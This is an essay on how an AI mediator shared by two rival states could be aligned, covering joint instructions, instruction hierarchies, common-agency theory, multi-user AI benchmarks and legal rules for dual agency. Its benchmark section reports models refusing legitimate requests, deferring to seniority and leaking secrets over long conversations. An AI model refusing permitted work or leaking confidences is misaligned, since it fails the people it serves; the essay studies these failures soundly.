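# What one AI serving two adversarial states should be aligned to

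## What would it mean for one AI to serve two rival states?

An AI mediator helps the parties to a dispute reach an agreement. It might explain each side's position to the other, suggest terms, or draft a text for both to sign. When the parties are rival states, both governments rely on the system, but much of what one wants from it would harm the other. Whoever builds the system has to decide what it should serve when the two governments' interests conflict. That decision is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and it depends on whose intentions the system should follow.

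A *principal* is a party that an agent acts for, and whose instructions or interests the agent should serve. For example, a lawyer's principal is the client, and an ambassador's principal is their government. An AI's *alignment target* is what its designers build it to serve, which may be someone's instructions, someone's interests, a procedure or a standard. A *mediator* is a third party that helps others reach agreement but cannot impose one. *Multi-principal alignment* is the problem of choosing and building an alignment target for one AI with several principals who want different things. This problem is hard when the principals are two rival states, because there is no authority above both to which the AI could refer a conflict.

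### What governments do with AI in late 2026

Governments already use AI to prepare their own side of negotiations. Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, gave an example on 27 November 2026. According to АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), a Russian news report, he said that a negotiator can ask a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how to make that agreement reflect the Russian position more and how to argue Russia's concerns better.

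ПРАЙМ's *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026) reported Dmitriev as saying that Russian models could be used to prepare a "geopolitical breakthrough". АПН found it unclear whether he meant a Russian model, since he had recently described his conversations about Russia with Grok, an American model. If envoys do consult foreign commercial models, officials on opposite sides of a negotiation could already be taking advice from the same system in separate conversations. The system would serve only one side in each conversation, and the two governments would not have agreed on how it should treat them, so it would not be acting as a mediator.

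The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, which is different from using one AI to talk to each other. Their 2024 dialogue in Geneva achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes this to mismatched expectations, because the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed in September 2026 to a new dialogue, with a round due in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The round had not yet taken place on November 17, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what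 would follow an alert.

Two days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi calls on both countries to keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible but differ, and an AI drafting a single record for both governments would have had to choose the wording.

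None of these public accounts describes two rival states sharing an AI mediator. Dmitriev described a tool for one side, and the American and Chinese arrangements have officials talking to each other. On this evidence, nobody has yet had to design a shared mediator in practice.

### Why one user's wishes do not settle it

Aligning an AI with even a single user is hard because what she types, what she means and what would be good for her can differ. A minister who asks for "the toughest possible inspection clause" may not want one so tough that the other side walks out. The AI can resolve such doubts by asking her. Her answer is authoritative because she is the only principal, and if she later changes her mind, the new answer replaces the old one.

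In Dmitriev's second question to the model, Russia is the principal, so a draft that favours Russia more is a better draft. If the same model served both Russia and a rival as principals, the rival's envoy would ask for a draft that favours the rival more. Where the two countries' interests conflict, the model cannot make a draft more favourable to both. Asking for clarification would not help, because each envoy would give a clear and sincere answer and the answers would conflict. A model that understood its users more accurately would still have two incompatible requests.

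Some simple rules for resolving conflicts between the two states' instructions would fail. An AI that obeyed the most recent instruction would redraft a treaty in favour of whichever envoy instructed it last. A vote would tie whenever the two states disagreed. Commercial developers often rank their principals, so that the developer's rules override those of a business that deploys the model, and the business's rules override a customer's requests. This works because the customer accepts a lower rank in exchange for the service. A state has much less reason to accept a lower rank in a system that helps to write its treaties, particularly below its rival.

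Rival states often share some goals, such as avoiding an accidental war or keeping a channel open during a crisis, and on those points an AI aligned with either government would act much as an AI aligned with the other. Where their goals differ, somebody has to choose what the AI should be aligned to, and both states have to accept the choice or there will be no shared system. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) poses the problem for two nations, "allies or adversaries", and points out that parties who cannot agree on a joint AI's policy will probably fall back on separate, competing AIs.

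### Four jobs, with more or less discretion

How much the choice of target matters depends on how much *discretion* the job gives the AI, meaning the choices left to it after it has followed its orders. A shared AI could have very little discretion or a great deal.

The states might use the AI only to carry messages. Algeria did this for the United States and Iran in 1980 and 1981, when the two governments would not meet face to face over the American hostages in Tehran. Even a messenger has a little discretion. If one government writes that it cannot accept inspections "at this stage", a translation closer to "not yet" invites a follow-up, while one closer to "not as things stand" may end the exchange. The governments can check the messenger afterwards by comparing what one sent with what the other received.

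Drafting terms leaves the AI much more to decide than carrying messages does. A treaty text has to define what counts as a missile, set deadlines, and provide for what happens when a state misses one. Either state can refuse the draft, so the AI imposes nothing. But the delegations negotiate from that draft, and any provision neither of them contests goes through as the AI wrote it. An AI employed only as a messenger is also drafting when it condenses a forty-page reply into one page.

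An AI that advised both states would talk to each in private. It might tell one government which of its rival's demands look firm, and tell the rival what the first government could be willing to trade. Formally it would have no more power than a drafter, but its discretion would be harder to see because each government would see only its own half of the advice. It could shift the outcome by giving one side a slightly gloomier forecast of what follows if the talks fail, and neither government would have a line in the treaty to object to. Human advisers in comparable positions are often *fiduciaries*, agents whom the law binds to put a client's interests before their own and to avoid conflicting loyalties. An AI advising two opposed governments would clearly have such a conflict.

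An AI would have the most discretion if it decided disputed points. It would then be an arbitrator rather than a mediator, because its rulings would bind both states. States sometimes accept binding rulings from humans. Egypt and Israel sent their border dispute at Taba to a tribunal, which ruled in 1988, but they allowed it to choose only between the positions the two governments had proposed for each boundary marker. A treaty could limit an AI in a similar way, for instance by letting it rule only on whether a particular launcher counts towards a limit.

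An AI that only carries messages between two rival states would deliver nearly the same messages whether it was built to follow instructions or to seek the best overall deal. But if the AI arbitrates a land dispute between them, the choice between those two targets could change which country gets the land.

### Four candidate targets, and a case that divides them

Suppose states A and B ask a shared AI to propose terms for a treaty on missile limits and inspections. State A has more missiles and suspects that B hides launchers, so A wants a high missile ceiling and intrusive inspections. State B has fewer missiles and many sites it would rather keep closed, so it wants a low ceiling and light inspections. Four packages of terms are feasible, and each state would take any of them over no treaty.

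| Package | Missile ceiling | Inspections | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | Low | Scheduled visits to declared sites | B |
| X | High | Short-notice visits to any suspected site | A |
| Y | Low | Short-notice visits to any suspected site | In between: each state wins one issue |
| Z | Middle | Scheduled visits, plus a small quota at short notice | In between: the states split both issues |

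The most modest target is the two states' own instructions. A would like the AI to press for X and B would like it to press for W, so the AI can act only on a *joint instruction*, one that both states have approved. So far they have approved only one sentence, which asks for terms on limits and inspections, and all four packages satisfy it. An AI with this target would set out the four packages or ask for further guidance, but it would have no basis for recommending any of them. Neither government gives up control, which is a major advantage when the subject is missiles, but the AI can't help any further where the delegations are stuck.

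Designers could instead have the AI pursue joint gains. *Joint gains* are the improvement an agreement makes available to the two states together over the *disagreement point*, which is what each state gets without an agreement. For A and B, the disagreement point is an arms race without inspections. An AI with this target would reject any package if another would leave one state better off and the other no worse off. If all four packages pass that test, the AI needs a rule for weighing a gain to A against a gain to B, and different rules can lead to different packages. Simply adding up the gains could even lead it to choose W or X, if the favoured state gains enough. The AI would then be recommending a lopsided treaty because the total is larger, which an AI confined to joint instructions would never do on its own initiative.

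A fair procedure spares the AI from comparing the packages. The states agree on a series of steps beforehand, and the AI follows them faithfully and proposes the result. The states might take turns striking packages off the list until one is left. If A starts, it will probably strike W. B then strikes X, and A removes whichever of Y and Z it likes less. If B starts, B gets that final choice. So where the states disagree about Y and Z, the result depends on who goes first, and the procedure's fairness may depend mostly on a coin toss for the opening move. Two AIs that faithfully follow different procedures could propose different treaties, even if both governments would call both procedures reasonable.

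An impartial standard comes from outside both states' wishes and applies the same rule to each, even where the result favours one. International law might supply the standard, or the safety of civilians, or the aim of making war less likely. If the standard is the fewest missiles, W and Y meet it equally well, and X and Z fall short. If it is the best chance of catching a cheat, X and Y do best. Neither standard selects Z, the compromise on both issues that two delegations might well have settled for, and each would permit a package that plainly favours one side. That may be the best reason for people who live within range of the missiles to want such a standard. But the governments asked for terms they could both sign, and if the AI proposed W on the ground that the world needs fewer missiles, A would want to know who had chosen the standard.

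## Can the AI simply follow both states' instructions?

A government that distrusts outside standards may prefer an AI that does what its principals tell it. Commercial models already work roughly this way, and their developers have had to decide what a model should do when its instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's instructions above those of the business that deploys the model, and the business's instructions above the user's. OpenAI's instructions consist of fixed rules and, ranked below them, system messages that only OpenAI can write. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one.

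That tie-break suits a single user who changes her mind, but with two envoys it would favor whichever one wrote last. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the document, and neither appears to change this order.

Neither state is likely to accept a rank below its rival, so a more promising idea is to give each state the final word on some questions. Suppose A decides the missile ceiling and B decides the inspections. A picks a high ceiling and B picks scheduled visits to declared sites. That combination isn't among the four feasible packages, so the AI would have nothing useful to propose. If B decides the ceiling and A decides the inspections, the result is a low ceiling with short-notice visits, which is package Y. The outcome therefore depends on who controls which issue, which the states would have to negotiate first. Splitting authority works better for matters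 that belong to only one side, such as what the AI may disclose from a state's own files.

### Acting only on joint instructions

If the two states are equals, the natural rule is that the AI acts only on joint instructions. Either state could propose an instruction, and the AI would show the exact wording to the other and start work once both had approved the same text. A message from only one state's envoy would count as information about that state's position, which the AI could use but would not have to obey.

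Commercial models rank the deploying business's instructions above a user's, and the two governments could use this ranking. They could enter the text they both approved as the business's instructions and give each envoy only a user's authority, so that neither envoy could override it. They would have to control the deploying account jointly, because a state that could edit the instructions alone would outrank the other.

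This rule protects each state from a rival that tries to turn the shared system against it. It also makes the AI fairly easy to audit, since everything it does should trace back to a sentence that both governments approved. But it gives each state a veto over everything the AI does, including trivial things. For example, if A and B can't agree on whether the AI may look at commercial satellite images, it doesn't look at them.

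A veto is more useful to the state that gains from delay. Suppose B is completing ten hidden launchers a month while A's production has stalled. If B takes three months to approve an instruction to draft inspection terms, it will have thirty more launchers when the drafting starts, without having refused anything. The AI could not set a deadline, because that would also need B's approval. The states could agree that a proposed instruction takes effect after thirty days unless one of them formally objects. B could still object, but only openly. The states should probably agree to this before either knows which of them will benefit from stalling.

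The AI also needs to know what to do when it has no current joint instruction. OpenAI prescribes inaction when two of its own top-level rules conflict, but here inaction can hurt one state more than the other. Suppose the AI watches for missile launches and alerts both governments, and its mandate expires during a crisis while they argue about renewing it. If the AI stops, the state with fewer satellites loses much of its warning, but if the AI continues, it acts without the authority of a state that may have wanted it to stop.

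OpenAI also requires a shutdown timer whenever a user lets a model act on its own. The model stops at a set time and resumes only if someone confirms a new mandate. This is a sensible precaution with one user, but if two states must both confirm, either can switch the AI off by withholding confirmation. The states would do better to agree in advance which tasks continue without confirmation, such as launch alerts, and which stop, such as treaty drafting.

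Many joint instructions will be ambiguous, because vague wording lets diplomats sign a text they disagree about. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", while the French has "des territoires", which can mean all of them. Governments have argued about the difference ever since. An AI jointly instructed to draw up a withdrawal timetable from that resolution would have to pick a reading or stop.

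Under OpenAI's guidance, an AI with unclear instructions should consider what the higher authority and the overall purpose imply, and ask before doing anything with serious consequences. Two equal states have no higher authority above them, and if they agreed on the purpose, they could probably have written the clause clearly. If the AI asked, the two states would give different answers, and it would then need a new joint instruction, which either could veto. The AI could point out the possible readings before the states approve a text, but some agreements exist only because nobody did that. It might instead settle an ambiguity itself when the choice makes little difference to either side, and refer the rest back to the states. Judging which ambiguities are minor would still give it considerable discretion, even though it is supposed to only follow instructions.

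### What if each state steers the AI separately?

Given these delays, A and B might be tempted to instruct the AI separately and leave it to balance their requests. Economists call this *common agency*, where several principals each try to steer one agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the classic model. The principals see the result but not the agent's action, so each announces what it will pay for each possible result, without coordinating with the others. The agent adds up the offers and chooses an action.

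Bernheim and Whinston proved that principals who act separately always get the action they end up with at the lowest total cost, but it may be the wrong action. In general, they do as well as a cooperating group only if the group could get its ideal action as cheaply as if it could watch the agent. Where being unable to watch the agent would leave even a cooperating group worse off, acting separately usually leaves the principals worse off still.

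When the result depends on the agent's effort, the agent typically does too little, because each of the two principals weighs only its half of the joint benefit from extra effort against the full cost. For example, suppose another month of work on the inspection clauses would cost 8 and be worth 6 to A and 6 to B. The work is worth 12 to the states together, but neither would pay 8 by itself to gain 6.

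Every principal in the model also has a veto, since any of them can drive the agent away with bad enough terms. As a result, there is always an equilibrium in which the agent does no work, because if the other principals offer very little, the last one may as well do the same. Two governments that each expect the other to block a shared AI could likewise end up without one, even if both would gain from having it.

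Rivals who compete for money can do worse still. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) models interest groups that pay a government in the hope of receiving transfers from it. Each group has to pay, because otherwise the government would favour the groups that do. Under fairly mild assumptions, the groups end up in a prisoners' dilemma, where each does what is best for itself but all of them lose, and the government captures the entire gain. The groups would be better off if they could all commit beforehand not to lobby for transfers.

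These results do not carry over directly to a language model, because it takes no payment. But states can influence a shared AI in other ways, such as private briefings, selective evidence and pressure on its developer to retrain it. A and B could put heavy resources into these and mostly cancel out each other's influence. The developer could also end up in the position of the government in that model, with two states bidding for its favour.

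The joint-instruction rule resembles the commitment that the interest groups would have liked to make, but it would need strict enforcement. Bernheim and Whinston found that an intermediary between the principals and the agent can restore the result the principals would get by cooperating, but only if they cannot also deal with the agent directly. So if A and B talk to the AI in private, they should be able to give it information but never instructions. This limit will be hard to enforce, because a well-chosen fact can change a draft as much as an order can.

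### The developer and its government

If A and B build their mediator on a commercial model, the model's developer becomes a third principal that ranks above them both. OpenAI's fixed rules, for example, would override even an instruction that both governments had signed. OpenAI can also add system messages that a deploying business may not know about, so neither state could tell from its own records whether the model had received extra instructions about one of them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) commits the company to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment would not clearly cover a mediator that two governments built for themselves on OpenAI's model.

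Some of OpenAI's policy should reassure governments that want an obedient mediator. The company aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative, partly because OpenAI would then be judging morality for everyone who uses them. Under this policy, a model should not push A towards fewer missiles merely because it thinks the world needs fewer. The model should still comply with applicable law, which can depend on where the developer and the user are, so a mediator for A and B might have to satisfy the laws of both states and of the United States.

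On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The news site Transformer complained in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that in practice it disrupted customers everywhere. Transformer also called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold.

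If A were the United States and B a foreign state, A could take the shared mediator away from B. If neither were the United States, Washington could still interrupt their talks for nearly three weeks. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions how well existing export rules fit an order like the one in June, but a legal victory months later would not help two governments that had lost their mediator during a crisis. The June order also does not look like an isolated case. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the American think tank Center for American Progress, argues that Washington's newer "voluntary" framework for advanced models is voluntary in name only.

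The two states could avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on computers they control together. No company or government could then switch it off remotely. The developer would have no continuing authority over the model, though its training choices would still shape how the model behaves.

### How well do current models serve several users?

Even with clear rules about whom to obey, a model may fail to follow them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. They describe the model's task as choosing an action *a* that solves this problem:

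maximise Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*), subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ, Π)

*Uᵢ* measures how well the action serves user *i*, who has private information *Cᵢ* and authority level *pᵢ*. The weight *wᵢ* sets how much that user counts. *F* is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the shared information *C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ and on a policy Π about who may know what and whose orders take precedence. For A and B, most of the difficulty lies in choosing the weights and the policy, which the formula takes as given. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining users' preferences to future work.

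The benchmark has three scenarios. In the first, users give the model conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue, and the AI should side with the chief executive. In the second, the AI guards confidential information, such as a salary database, from people who may falsely claim permission to see it. In the third, it has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. The first scenario allows a direct comparison between requests that are compatible and requests that conflict:

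| Model | Execution accuracy, compatible requests | Execution accuracy, conflicting requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, also had the best average score on the whole benchmark, so two states that ran their own model would not necessarily get a worse one for this kind of work.

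Several models protected secrets less well as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and treaty talks last far longer than ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on serving people who had permission. A mediator like that would keep A's secrets from B but might also refuse to show A its own files.

Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task, with a best success rate of 80.1%. When Yang and colleagues reran it on four models with a single organiser answering for everybody and the participants' constraints unchanged, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of separate people, which a mediator between states can't avoid.

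None of this tests two equals who disagree. Where users' orders conflict, the benchmark supplies a hierarchy that determines the right answer. The meeting task gives people equal weight, but they all want the meeting to happen. Some models lost ten or more points on conflicts that had a right answer, which is discouraging for conflicts that don't have one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did 6.7 points worse when the user with the most authority had a junior job title, which suggests that it partly deferred to seniority. A model might similarly defer to the more powerful of two states, which one could test by swapping the states' names and checking whether its answers change.

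In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) tried to make models more reliable by using separate software to enforce the rules. The software fixes each user's permissions before the model runs. It gives each user a separate run of the model, without access to other users' conversations, and blocks any reply containing text that the user isn't allowed to see. On Muses-Bench, it protected the private information against every type of attack and raised instruction-following accuracy by up to 48.9 points.

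Separate runs would suit two governments that distrust each other. The final check is less useful to them because it only looks for forbidden text. If the AI never proposes a missile ceiling below A's secret minimum, B's analysts can work out that minimum even though no message contains it.

The software also requires the AI to satisfy the core goals of every user at the highest level of authority. If A and B both hold that level and their core goals are incompatible, no action satisfies the rule. The software would then give each state the same veto it had under joint instructions, and the states would still need some other way to choose between their goals.

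### Does training for loyalty work against neutrality?

Some researchers work on agents that serve several people, while others want agents that reliably take one side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether an agent stays loyal to its principal while it talks to a counterparty with different interests. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that disputes bills on customers' behalf. In one of the paper's examples, a woman selling a car asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells her agent to keep the lower figure secret. The agent fails if it reveals that figure, gives in to pressure from the buyer, or hints that she is keen to sell. It also fails if it refuses her reasonable requests.

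Li and Shi's benchmark has 75 such cases. On a core set of 36, each run under three system prompts, nine of 13 models failed at most 19.5% of the time, three failed more than half the time, and one fell in between. The three worst models rarely leaked secrets and mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests. Li and Shi also wrote a prompt with seven loyalty rules, under which the nine better models all failed at most 20% of the time. Separately, they trained small open-weight models to behave more loyally. With both methods, agents that leaked less refused more.

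A mediator needs some of the same skills. It has to keep A's secret minimum from a persistent envoy of B, and a few of the cases test whether an agent protects third parties' confidences. But in Li and Shi's setting, helping the other party can count as a failure, whereas a mediator is supposed to help both sides. It should take B's objections to A seriously and find out whether A could change its position. An agent that had learned to defend its principal's position would be bad at this. It might also pick a side by accident. For example, if A's ministry wrote the first briefing and B joined a week later, the agent might treat A as its principal and B as the party to guard against.

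Li and Shi did not test agents with two opposed principals, so we don't know whether loyalty training has this effect. The better models in their study could often tell a principal's request from an outsider's probing. Perhaps a briefing that named two principals would lead them to protect both, though models trained almost entirely on cases with one side to defend seem a little more likely not to. Researchers could find out fairly easily by testing the small loyalty-trained models, before and after that training, on disputes with two principals. Until someone does, A and B should be wary of building their mediator on a model that its developer has trained to bargain for paying customers.

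## Can one agent be loyal to two opposed clients?

An AI that defends one side makes a poor mediator, but each government still wants some of what a loyal adviser provides. It wants to speak frankly without its rival finding out what it said, and to be warned before it makes a mistake. People have long wanted the same from lawyers, estate agents and trustees. Two opposed clients sometimes share one of these agents, and the law sets out in some detail how much the agent can give to both.

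The usual legal definition of an agent suggests that serving two opposed clients may be difficult. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes it from the Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American case law: an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The agent is a fiduciary and owes the principal, here the client, several duties. *Loyalty* includes using what the agent knows for the client's benefit. *Confidentiality* means neither revealing the client's secrets nor using them against the client. *Candour* means telling the client everything the agent knows that is relevant to the client's decisions. With one client these duties support each other, because a client who trusts the agent with secrets gets better advice.

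### How the duties collide

Suppose B tells the shared AI in private that the engines in its twenty oldest launchers are failing, and that it will scrap them next year whatever happens. The next day A asks the AI whether to accept a lower missile ceiling if B scraps twenty launchers in return.

Candour requires the AI to tell A that it would be trading for something it will get anyway. Confidentiality forbids this, because the fact came from B. If the AI recommends the trade without mentioning the engines, it gives A advice it knows is bad. If it advises A to refuse without giving a reason, it uses B's secret against B, and A's analysts may well guess the reason. It could decline to answer, but if it has answered twenty similar questions before, A will notice. It could resign, but that would also give A a hint, and would leave both governments without an adviser.

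A more capable or more conscientious AI would face the same choice. The conflict comes from duties that require the agent to act, by using a fact for the client or passing it on. The agent can't use one fact to benefit both clients when what helps A hurts B. The duties also forbid some acts, such as exploiting a client's secret or lying. An agent can usually obey these prohibitions towards both clients at once, since it can leave B's secret alone without compromising anything A confided.

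### What lawyers may do for both sides

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, a lawyer has a conflict if representing one client would be directly adverse to another, or if duties to one would probably limit what she can do for the other. She may go ahead only if each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. Even with consent, she must reasonably believe she can represent each of them competently and diligently, the representation must be legal, and the clients can't be suing each other in the same proceeding.

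State courts can adopt the association's model rules, and the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) include detailed comments on this rule. A lawyer may not represent several parties to a negotiation "whose interests are fundamentally antagonistic to each other", even if they all consent. She may jointly represent people who broadly want the same thing, such as partners founding a business or heirs dividing an estate, but not clients who are about to enter contentious negotiations with each other.

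A and B's missile talks would probably fail this test. But if the same two governments wanted help setting up a crisis hotline, they would look more like the business partners. Whether one agent can serve two rivals may depend on the task as well as on how hostile they are.

The Missouri comments resolve the launcher problem by removing secrecy between the clients. Each client has a right to know anything that bears on the joint work and might affect its interests. So the lawyer should warn both at the start that she will share what they tell her, and that she will have to withdraw if one of them insists on hiding something material. There are limited exceptions, such as when two companies in a joint venture agree that she will keep each one's trade secrets from the other, and she reasonably concludes that this won't harm the work. If the joint representation fails, she will ordinarily have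 to stop representing both clients.

A shared AI on these terms could draft a treaty well, but it would be much less useful for finding a hidden overlap between the two states' positions, because neither state would tell the AI anything it wouldn't tell its rival.

Informed consent also seems especially difficult for states. To judge the risk of sharing a lawyer, a client may need to know a fact that the other client refuses to disclose, and then the lawyer can't properly ask for consent. B could hardly explain to A how risky a shared adviser would be without revealing what B was hiding. Governments are better placed than most clients to consent to future conflicts, because such consent is more likely to be valid when an experienced client has independent legal advice, and foreign ministries have many lawyers. But a client can withdraw consent at any time, so A and B would need to agree beforehand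 what happens to the AI's files if one of them leaves.

American lawyers once had a separate rule, Rule 2.2, for acting as an "intermediary" between their own clients, a role halfway between representing them and mediating. The American Bar Association's reform commission recommended deleting the rule, and the reporter's notes to *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 2.2*, Vermont's version, give the commission's reasons. It was convinced that lawyers had not understood the concept well. The rule also barred a lawyer from continuing to represent either client after the intermediation failed, even if neither client objected, and lawyers could avoid this restriction by treating the work as ordinary joint representation. Vermont deleted its version in 2009, and its notes mention the potential confusion between "intermediation" and mediation.

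Lawyers who mediate now come under a different rule. In the American Bar Association's *Rule 2.4 Lawyer Serving as Third-Party Neutral*, a neutral helps "two or more persons who are not clients of the lawyer". She must tell parties without lawyers that she doesn't represent them and, if they seem confused, explain how her role differs from that of a lawyer representing a client. Since none of the parties is her client, she has no conflict between clients. Under another of the association's rules, she can't later represent one of the parties in the same matter unless all of them consent in writing. An AI that mediated and then advised A privately would raise the same concern, particularly if it remembered the mediation.

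I think the designers of a shared AI should learn from the failure of Rule 2.2.

 If a developer tells two governments that its system works for both of them, each may expect an advocate and confide in it accordingly.

### Estate agents and trustees

An estate agent sometimes represents both the seller and the buyer of a house, which Americans call *dual agency*. Where the law allows it, both parties must consent, and their consent reduces the agent's duties. New York's required disclosure form includes a warning that they are giving up their right to undivided loyalty. In practice, the agent stops advising either party on price and doesn't reveal the lowest price the seller would accept or the highest the buyer would pay.

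Florida has abolished dual agency, but a broker there can serve both parties as a "transaction broker", a role the statute describes as a limited, non-fiduciary form of representation. She has to deal honestly and fairly, use skill and care, and keep secret each party's price limits and motives, such as a seller's eagerness to sell. But she has to tell the buyer about any defect she knows of that materially affects the home's value and isn't easy to see, such as rotten beams.

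That distinction is useful, but it has limits in the launcher case. The failing engines look like a defect in what A is buying, while B's plan to scrap the launchers anyway looks like a motive. A broker would have to disclose the engine failures and keep the plan secret, but anyone who heard about the failures could guess the plan. A and B would need to list in advance which kinds of facts the AI must disclose, and B would presumably argue for a short list.

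Trustees come closer to serving two opposed people fully. Suppose a man leaves money in trust so that his widow gets the income for life and his children get the capital when she dies. High-yield bonds favour the widow, while the children would do better with shares that pay low dividends but rise in value. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, requires the trustee to act impartially, with due regard to the interests of both the widow and the children. Impartiality doesn't require equal treatment, so if the trust deed puts the widow's comfort first, the trustee should too.

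The widow can consent to an investment that would otherwise breach the trustee's duty, provided she knows the important facts, but she can't consent on the children's behalf. The deed can't excuse the trustee from acting in good faith either. The arrangement works because somebody other than the beneficiaries fixed the trust's purpose, and a court can give directions when the deed is unclear. Two rival states would have to write the deed themselves, and their existing disputes would probably lead them to disagree about its purpose too.

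Agency law sets a similar minimum for anyone who acts for two principals with their consent. Under the Restatement, the agent must act in good faith, tell each principal that it also acts for the other, and deal fairly with both. It must also tell each principal any facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgment, except those the principal already knows or doesn't wish to know. That exception would let A agree not to hear B's secrets. A wouldn't know what the secrets were when it agreed, but it could know what kinds to expect.

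### Switzerland between Russia and Georgia

The closest precedent between states is probably the *protecting power*, a country that looks after another's interests where the other has no embassy. Russia and Georgia broke off relations after their war in August 2008. Switzerland has represented Georgia in Russia and Russia in Georgia since March 2009, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Georgia*. The mandate was still running in 2026, although Switzerland had adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, according to the department's *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Russia* (2026).

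Russia and Georgia each had to accept Switzerland both as its own representative and as the other's. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires the host country's consent before a third state can represent another country there, in an article reproduced in acts.co.za's *Diplomatic Immunities and Privileges Act, 2001* (2001). Swissinfo's *Swiss step in to ease Caucasus tensions* reported that Russia signed its agreement with Switzerland in December 2008 and Georgia signed the following month.

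Switzerland's tasks are narrow. Russia and Georgia use their own staff for administrative, technical and consular work, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs describes their offices as under Swiss protection. In Tbilisi, the Russian section occupies the former Russian embassy but is formally part of the Swiss one. Mexico and Ecuador have had the same arrangement since June 2024. Switzerland also passes messages between the two sides. Tim Guldimann, a former Swiss ambassador in Tehran, told Swissinfo that under the similar mandate between Iran and the United States, the Swiss embassy receives a written message, reads it and forwards it, "with a comment if necessary".

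Switzerland has two opposed clients, but work like this rarely requires it to choose between them. Russia loses nothing, for example, when a Georgian consul in Moscow renews a passport.

In August 2011 the Georgian section in Moscow lost its electricity twice and had to suspend its consular services. Georgia's foreign ministry accused Russia of violating its agreement with Switzerland, according to GHN's *Statement of the Georgian Foreign Ministry*. A representative of only Georgia could have pressed Moscow as hard as it liked, but Switzerland also represented Russia and needed Russia's consent to stay.

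Three months later Switzerland took on the much more ambitious job of mediating a customs agreement between Russia and Georgia, which cleared the way for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. The Swiss government's *Successful mediation between Russia and Georgia by Switzerland* (2011) says Switzerland did this on the basis of its protecting mandate. So a narrow job may build enough trust for a wider one, though mediating between the two countries was a different job from representing either of them.

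Ukraine also wanted Switzerland to represent it in Russia. Lokmat Times' *Ukraine wants Switzerland to represent interests in Russia* (2022) reported that the two countries had finished negotiating a mandate by August 2022, but still needed Russia's consent. Russia refused, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral, and its ambassador was still saying so in 2026, according to the Russian magazine Профиль. Yet Russia has kept Switzerland as its representative in Georgia. A government may accept an agent it considers biased if the job leaves little room for bias. Two opposed states might likewise accept a shared AI that only carried messages, even if one of them distrusted its developer.

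### Could the law make the developer loyal?

Unlike a dishonest lawyer, an AI cannot lose a licence, so any legal duties would have to fall on the company behind it. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed duties of this kind for online companies that collect personal data. He argued that these companies should owe their users narrower versions of the duties doctors and lawyers have, and above all should not use people's data against them.

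Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company like Facebook would have divided loyalties if it owed a duty to its users. Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and its reliance on targeted advertising gives it reasons to collect more data and hold people's attention for longer than is good for them. Khan and Pozen doubted that a duty to users could change much while that business model remained.

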